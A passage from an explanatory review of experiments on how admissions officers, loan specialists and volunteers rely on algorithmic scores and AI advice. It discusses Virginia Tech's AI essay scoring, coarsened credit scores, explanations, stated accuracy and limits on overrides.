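The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score did not have a substantial effect, and one point does sound small. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a rise of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. At the top of that range, about 75 of the 7,150 or so people who had the lower score displayed would have got in with the other one. (The university has a limited number of places, so in practice others would have lost theirs.)

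Most of the disagreements were also small, with about 72% being only one or two steps on the ten-step scale. An officer might sensibly treat a 6 and a 7 alike but still pay attention to the difference between a 4 and an 8.

Lee and colleagues looked for larger effects where the models were further apart, and reported that the results went up and down without a pattern. Their breakdown appears to contain an error. In the cases where Model 1 gave the higher score, the estimates for each size of gap have the wrong sign. For example, when Model 1's score was three steps higher, 5.3% of applicants got in if officers saw it and 1.6% if they saw Model 2's. That is a gain of 3.7 points from the higher score, but the published estimate is a loss of 3.7. Correcting the signs and combining both directions gives these results:

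| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

The effect now grows over the first three rows, as it would if officers gave the score some weight. For gaps of two to six steps combined, the higher score raised the admission rate from about 3% by about 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.4), an increase that chance alone would seldom produce.

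The result is still not convincing evidence of reliance. It depends on leaving out the one-step gaps, which is a sensible choice but one made after seeing the data. Starting from three steps instead gives an estimate of 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.5, which could be chance. In the five-step row, the percentages imply only about 12 admissions, 11 of them among applicants shown with the lower score. Officers would hardly reject people for having a higher score. If chance can produce that pattern, it may also have produced some of the gains in the rows above.

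A similar problem affects the check on strong applicants, those with a 9 or 10 from at least one model. About 9% of them got in, so a score would be most likely to change a decision in this group. Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points and two significant results in opposite directions. With the signs corrected, the average is about +0.5 points, and both significant results favour the higher score. But the standard error is about 1 point, and the group is too small to show whether the score mattered.

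The overall finding holds, since officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically. But they may still have relied on it moderately when the scores were far apart.

Officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Every applicant in it had a score, so it also couldn't show whether having any number on the screen made officers read essays less carefully, because that would have affected both groups equally.

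The result doesn't support the idea that people rely on scores most where uncertainty is greatest. The two models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the scale, whom Lee and colleagues describe as the hardest to decide on. That is doubtful, because a university that admits about 5% of applicants rejects nearly everyone in the middle. The officers also saw only one score for each applicant. They couldn't know that a model trained on one more year of data would have produced a different score, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a score they knew to be uncertain.

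### Essay scores at Virginia Tech

Lee and colleagues cite an industry survey suggesting that about half of American admissions offices were using AI tools by 2023. The survey covers more than tools that score individual applicants, so it is weak evidence of how often admissions officers see such scores. According to the advice site College Help Guide, which cites an investigation by the student newspaper, the University of North Carolina has scored essays automatically since 2019.

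Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays, and until autumn 2025 two people read and scored each one. An AI model has replaced one of the readers, according to Fortune (2025). The model learned from past applicants' essays and the university's scoring guide. If the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. Virginia Tech (2025) says that people still make every admission decision.

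The main attraction of using AI to read essays is the time it saves. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) give a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. With four essays per application and two readers per essay, people would have to do about 460,000 readings. The AI spares them half of these, minus the readings of essays that still go to a second person.

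An officer who marks an essay before seeing this score can't over-rely on it in the usual way. The score mainly affects which essays get another human reading. This will tend to catch mistakes by a careless or tired reader, but it may miss a prejudice that readers share. If past readers undervalued essays in an unusual style, a model that learned from their scores will probably undervalue them too. Its score will then match the human reader's, and nobody will reread the essay. Lu and Yin's volunteers also risked missing errors they shared with the model.

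Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness and will keep monitoring it. But accurate scores don't show how the system affects admission. To find out, the university could keep two human readers for a random sample of applicants and compare their admission results with those of the other applicants. Fortune reports that several other colleges are interested in the technology but are waiting to see how people react to Virginia Tech's use of it.

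## Does presenting a score differently improve decisions?

A university can choose how to present a score to its admissions officers, although it can't make its students' results easier to predict. It could show a probability, a band, or a yes or no. It could also add a reason for the score or a figure for the model's accuracy, or hold the score back until the officer has formed a view. Lenders and courts have the same choices. Any of these changes might alter how much people rely on a score without improving their decisions.

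### People with AI against the better of the two

In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. (The second comparison is slightly harsh, because luck helps determine which of two similar performers comes out ahead.)

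The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 90% at classifying birds and from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, where they would have done better to copy the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

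Scores for loans, bail and grades have generally predicted better than unaided people, as with the hotel reviews. The pooled result suggests that people decide better with such a score than without it, but that when they change the score, their decisions are on average worse than if they had followed it unchanged. Individual results varied widely, though, and the volunteers who saw photographs of houses beat the model.

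A later meta-analysis found much the same pattern for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis provides little direct evidence about credit scores or bail checklists. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which suggests caution about evidence from online volunteers.

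### Two ways to lose accuracy

The framework by Guo and colleagues separately measures the harm from following a score too often or too rarely and the harm from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a loan officer and a credit model disagree about 100 applications, so exactly one of the two is right each time. The model is right about 40 of the 50 applicants with long credit histories, but only 20 of the 50 with little credit history.

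| How the officer decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Follows the model on long histories and herself on thin files | 70 |
| Always follows the model | 60 |
| Follows the model in 30 cases, all with long histories | 58 |
| Follows the model in 50 cases picked at random | 50 |
| Follows the model in 30 cases picked at random | 46 |

The officer in the last row made 46 correct decisions, 24 fewer than the best possible 70. If she had followed the model as often as she did, but in the best cases, she would have made 58. Guo and colleagues call the 12 decisions lost by following the model too rarely (from 70 to 58) reliance loss, and the 12 lost by not choosing the best cases in which to follow it (from 58 to 46) discrimination loss.

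The officer who follows the model in 50 random cases has no reliance loss, since 50 is the ideal number. She still loses 20 decisions, and would do better to follow the model every time. Telling her that the model is generally good or bad won't help her much, because she needs to know that it is weak on thin files.

### Showing loan specialists less

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether lending professionals make better decisions when they see a less detailed version of the score. In October and November 2024 they recruited American loan officers, underwriters and processors with at least a year's experience. The 149 who finished the experiment had worked in the field for 12 years on average. Most were recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, and about a quarter through a site for paid research participants, with extra checks on their experience.

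The specialists judged real applications to the lender Home Credit. They saw the loan amount and the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong trained a machine-learning model on records of 300,000 Home Credit applicants to predict whether each would repay on time. The model's inputs included everything the specialists saw.

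After ten practice cases, each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no score from the model, and in another they saw its estimated probability of repayment. In the other three they learned only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. Before starting, they were told what share of applicants repay, how well they had done on the practice cases, and how the model performed. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who repaid or refusing someone who didn't.

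| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No score | 67.8% |
| Probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut raised accuracy by 4 percentage points compared with the probability and by 6 points compared with no score. Both differences were statistically significant, but the standard error was 1.7 points, so the cut's true advantage over the probability could plausibly be from 1 to 7 points. The probability did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no score.

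These gains are modest compared with two simple alternatives. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model 82%. The 50% cutoff closed about a third of the gap between the model alone and specialists who saw the probability.

The specialists also decided faster with the 50% cut, taking 42.6 seconds per application, about 3 seconds less than with the probability. When offered a choice at the end, however, 69 wanted the probability, 45 wanted a cut and 35 wanted no help. Many of those asked to pick an ideal cut put it above 50%.

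### How less information can help

Once the specialists had seen the score, they had no reason to weigh their own opinion. The model had already used every fact they had, and Dreyfuss and Hoong confirmed that the specialists' estimates added no predictive information to the score. An ideal decision-maker would have approved everyone with a score above 50% and refused everyone else. The specialists instead combined the score with their own reading of the file, which in effect counted the same facts twice.

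To see why a cut helps, imagine a specialist who averages her own estimate with the score and approves if the result is above 50%. Suppose applicants above the 50% cut have an average score of 80%. When she learns only that an applicant is above the cut, she uses 80% as that applicant's score.

| Her own estimate | Score | Average if she sees the probability | Average if she sees "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
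| 45% | 52% | 48.5%, so she refuses | 62.5%, so she approves |
| 45% | 90% | 67.5%, so she approves | 62.5%, so she approves |
| 15% | 90% | 52.5%, so she approves | 47.5%, so she refuses |

She ought to approve all three. Without the cut, she wrongly rejects the first applicant. With it, she approves that applicant, because the message groups them with much stronger ones. Her decision on the second doesn't change. But she now rejects the third, because she no longer knows how strong the score is and her own low estimate outweighs the message. The cut improves her decisions overall if applicants like the first are more common than those like the third.

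The real specialists seem to have done this. They followed the 50% message fairly closely when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and otherwise tended to use their own estimate. The cut mainly helped them approve people who would repay but whom they would otherwise have refused. In this experiment, reliance and decision quality improved together because the specialists' own judgement added nothing to the score.

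A cut at 70% groups an applicant who has a 60% chance of repaying with much weaker ones, and pushes the specialist toward wrongly refusing the loan. The 50% cut was right here because both kinds of error had the same effect on the bonus. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should put the cut at an 80% chance of repayment.

A loan officer who knows something the model doesn't needs to see the actual score. Suppose an applicant shows her a signed job offer that raises the chance of repayment by 15 points. She should approve the loan if the score is 45% and refuse it if the score is 10%, but she can't tell these cases apart if she sees only that the applicant is "below 50%". A cut is therefore most useful where officers only reread the model's data. It could do harm at a lender like the Chinese one, whose officers interviewed applicants and learned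 about family support.

The experiment also left out much of real lending. The decisions were hypothetical, the files were short, and the specialists never judged anyone the lender had refused, because Home Credit's records show repayment only for people who received a loan. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from a similar simplification when online volunteers checked facts.

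Some specialists benefited much more than others. Men and women did about equally well without a score, but the 50% cut raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. Less experienced specialists started about 8 points behind the others and made up roughly half of that with the model's help. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from a statistical model that choosing the best display for each person would add another 2.5 points, but they did not test this on the specialists.

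### Stating how accurate the model is

An officer who underrates a credit model might follow it more often if she knew how accurate it was. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 participants who predicted loan outcomes with help from a model described as 75% accurate. Some also read an analogy explaining the figure.

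Neither the figure nor the analogy stopped people from relying on the model too little. The analogies slightly increased how much some participants said they trusted the model, but didn't change their reliance or their results. A second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several subjects, found the same. He and colleagues think the participants overestimated their own skill. If so, participants needed to know how often they themselves were wrong, as well as how accurate the model was.

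Stating a higher accuracy for a model has had some effect on how much people rely on it. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, people predicted whether someone would want a second date. When they weren't told the model's accuracy, their final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time. Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made no difference, while 90% and 95% raised agreement to only about 80%. The effect disappeared after participants saw how well the model had done on their own cases. Lu and Yin's volunteers, on a similar task, did rely more on the model with the higher stated accuracy.

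Telling people a model's accuracy can therefore change their reliance a little, but these studies give no good evidence that it improves decisions. A single accuracy figure also can't show which cases to doubt. Surprisingly, when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, they found less discrimination loss among people who saw the model's accuracy than among people who saw a heatmap explaining each prediction. The reason isn't obvious, since the accuracy figure was the same for every review.

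Showing a confidence figure for each case has more potential. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the confidence was more informative, people using the AI were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone. The fitted line implies that going from useless to perfect confidence would raise their accuracy, relative to the better of the two alone, by about 10 percentage points.

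This seems to conflict with the loan experiment, because a probability already conveys a kind of confidence. A 95% chance of repaying is a more confident prediction than a 52% chance, and the 50% cutoff hides the difference. The results may differ because confidence is useful to people who have something of their own to weigh against the score, and those specialists had nothing. In the house-price experiments that showed a range with each estimate, the range mainly changed how far people moved, which is separate from whether they moved in the right cases.

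### Explanations

On average, explanations haven't helped people notice when a model is wrong, though that is their purpose. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of confidence significantly affected how well people performed with AI. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which tested explanations and other changes. The changes improved reliance in 7 experiments, worsened it in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6.

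An experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests why. Participants answered questions from the American law school entrance test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved their answers when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Explanations of this kind give people reasons to accept the AI's answer, and people have difficulty rejecting a wrong answer when the reasons are plausible.

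Bansal and colleagues thought that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that reliance was higher than ideal, but found that this cost very little accuracy. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. (Their main estimate assumes an ideal decider who can learn almost everything from the data, which makes this loss look larger. They report the same conclusions from a more cautious method.)

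Explanations might work better if people could check them against results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although this estimate rests on 24 results and the true difference could easily be zero.

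None of those studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. If explanations are useful because of feedback, lenders, courts and universities are poorly placed to benefit, because they get feedback late or not at all.

Language models can now write an explanation in ordinary sentences, which may make it easier to understand and more persuasive. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when a generative AI gave explanations. They describe this result as exploratory and report the link only for that comparison. If the AI is usually more accurate than the person, an explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

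Evidence on explanations in the four fields is limited. According to a summary by He and colleagues, explanations helped only on the loan task in one of Green's experiments on loans and pretrial release. Seeing a simple pricing formula did not help volunteers value Manhattan apartments, and the apparent benefit of fairness charts in the parole experiment may have been due to chance.

### Judging before seeing the score

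An officer who reads the file and commits to a view before seeing the score can't use the score as a starting point. This should reduce anchoring, and it gives her a chance to notice facts she might otherwise skip.

In the 2021 experiment on predicting re-arrest, some online participants made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, while others saw the algorithm's prediction alongside the question. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the people who predicted first came closer to relying on the algorithm the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

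In a smaller test within their loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong checked whether asking specialists for an early estimate affected their decisions. They asked for one before showing the second piece of information, usually the score, in 90% of cases, and asked only at the end in the rest. The early estimate made no systematic difference to the specialists' decisions or final estimates.

Judging first may therefore improve reliance somewhat, but neither experiment shows that it improves decisions. The specialists' result suggests that asking people for a first answer doesn't greatly change how they use the score, which is reassuring for the many experiments that ask for one. In a real office, judging first would take time, because the officer would have to read every file properly, including the easy ones.

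### Limiting overrides

An organisation can also change what people are allowed to do with a score, for example by capping the number of overrides or allowing them only in certain types of cases.

In the invented example, the officer who follows the model in 30 random cases overrides it 70 times and is right 46 times. If the lender allows her only 20 overrides and she still picks them at random, she is right 56 times. The cap reduces her reliance loss, but even a stricter cap can't get her above the 60 she would get by always following the model, because it doesn't make her any better at choosing when to override.

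If the lender instead allows overrides only on thin files, she follows the model on all 50 long histories and gets about 40 right. On the thin files she still overrides at random, 35 times out of 50, and gets about 27 right. Her total is about 67, close to the best possible 70. The rule helps because she can't tell for herself where the model is weak, but it works only if the lender has identified those cases correctly.

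Nobody appears to have compared these two rules in a trial in any of the four fields. The closest evidence is on having people and AI handle different parts of a task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had set such a division in advance. Their average gain over the better of people or AI working alone was 0.22 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found that some division of labour was associated with better results, compared with people alone and with the better of the two. That link is exploratory too, and a division of labour may simply be more common in tasks that suit it.

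Strict limits may also make people less willing to use a score. According to He and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to rely on a system if they could change its answer somewhat. Some overrides are also worth keeping, such as those the suppliers made in the trade-credit experiment.

The case for letting people intervene depends on their doing so where the algorithm is wrong, but participants in Sele and Chugunova's study were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In the invented example, an officer who overrides the model on 35 long histories and 15 thin files is right 42 times, compared with 50 if she had picked at random.

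One possible reason is that the algorithm's worst recommendations often come in cases that people also find hard. The volunteers who counted crowds in photographs apparently caught bad advice only on the easy pictures. A loan officer would have the same trouble with an unusual business that she doesn't understand and the model can't score accurately. She will tend to step in on familiar cases, where she feels confident but her corrections are least needed.
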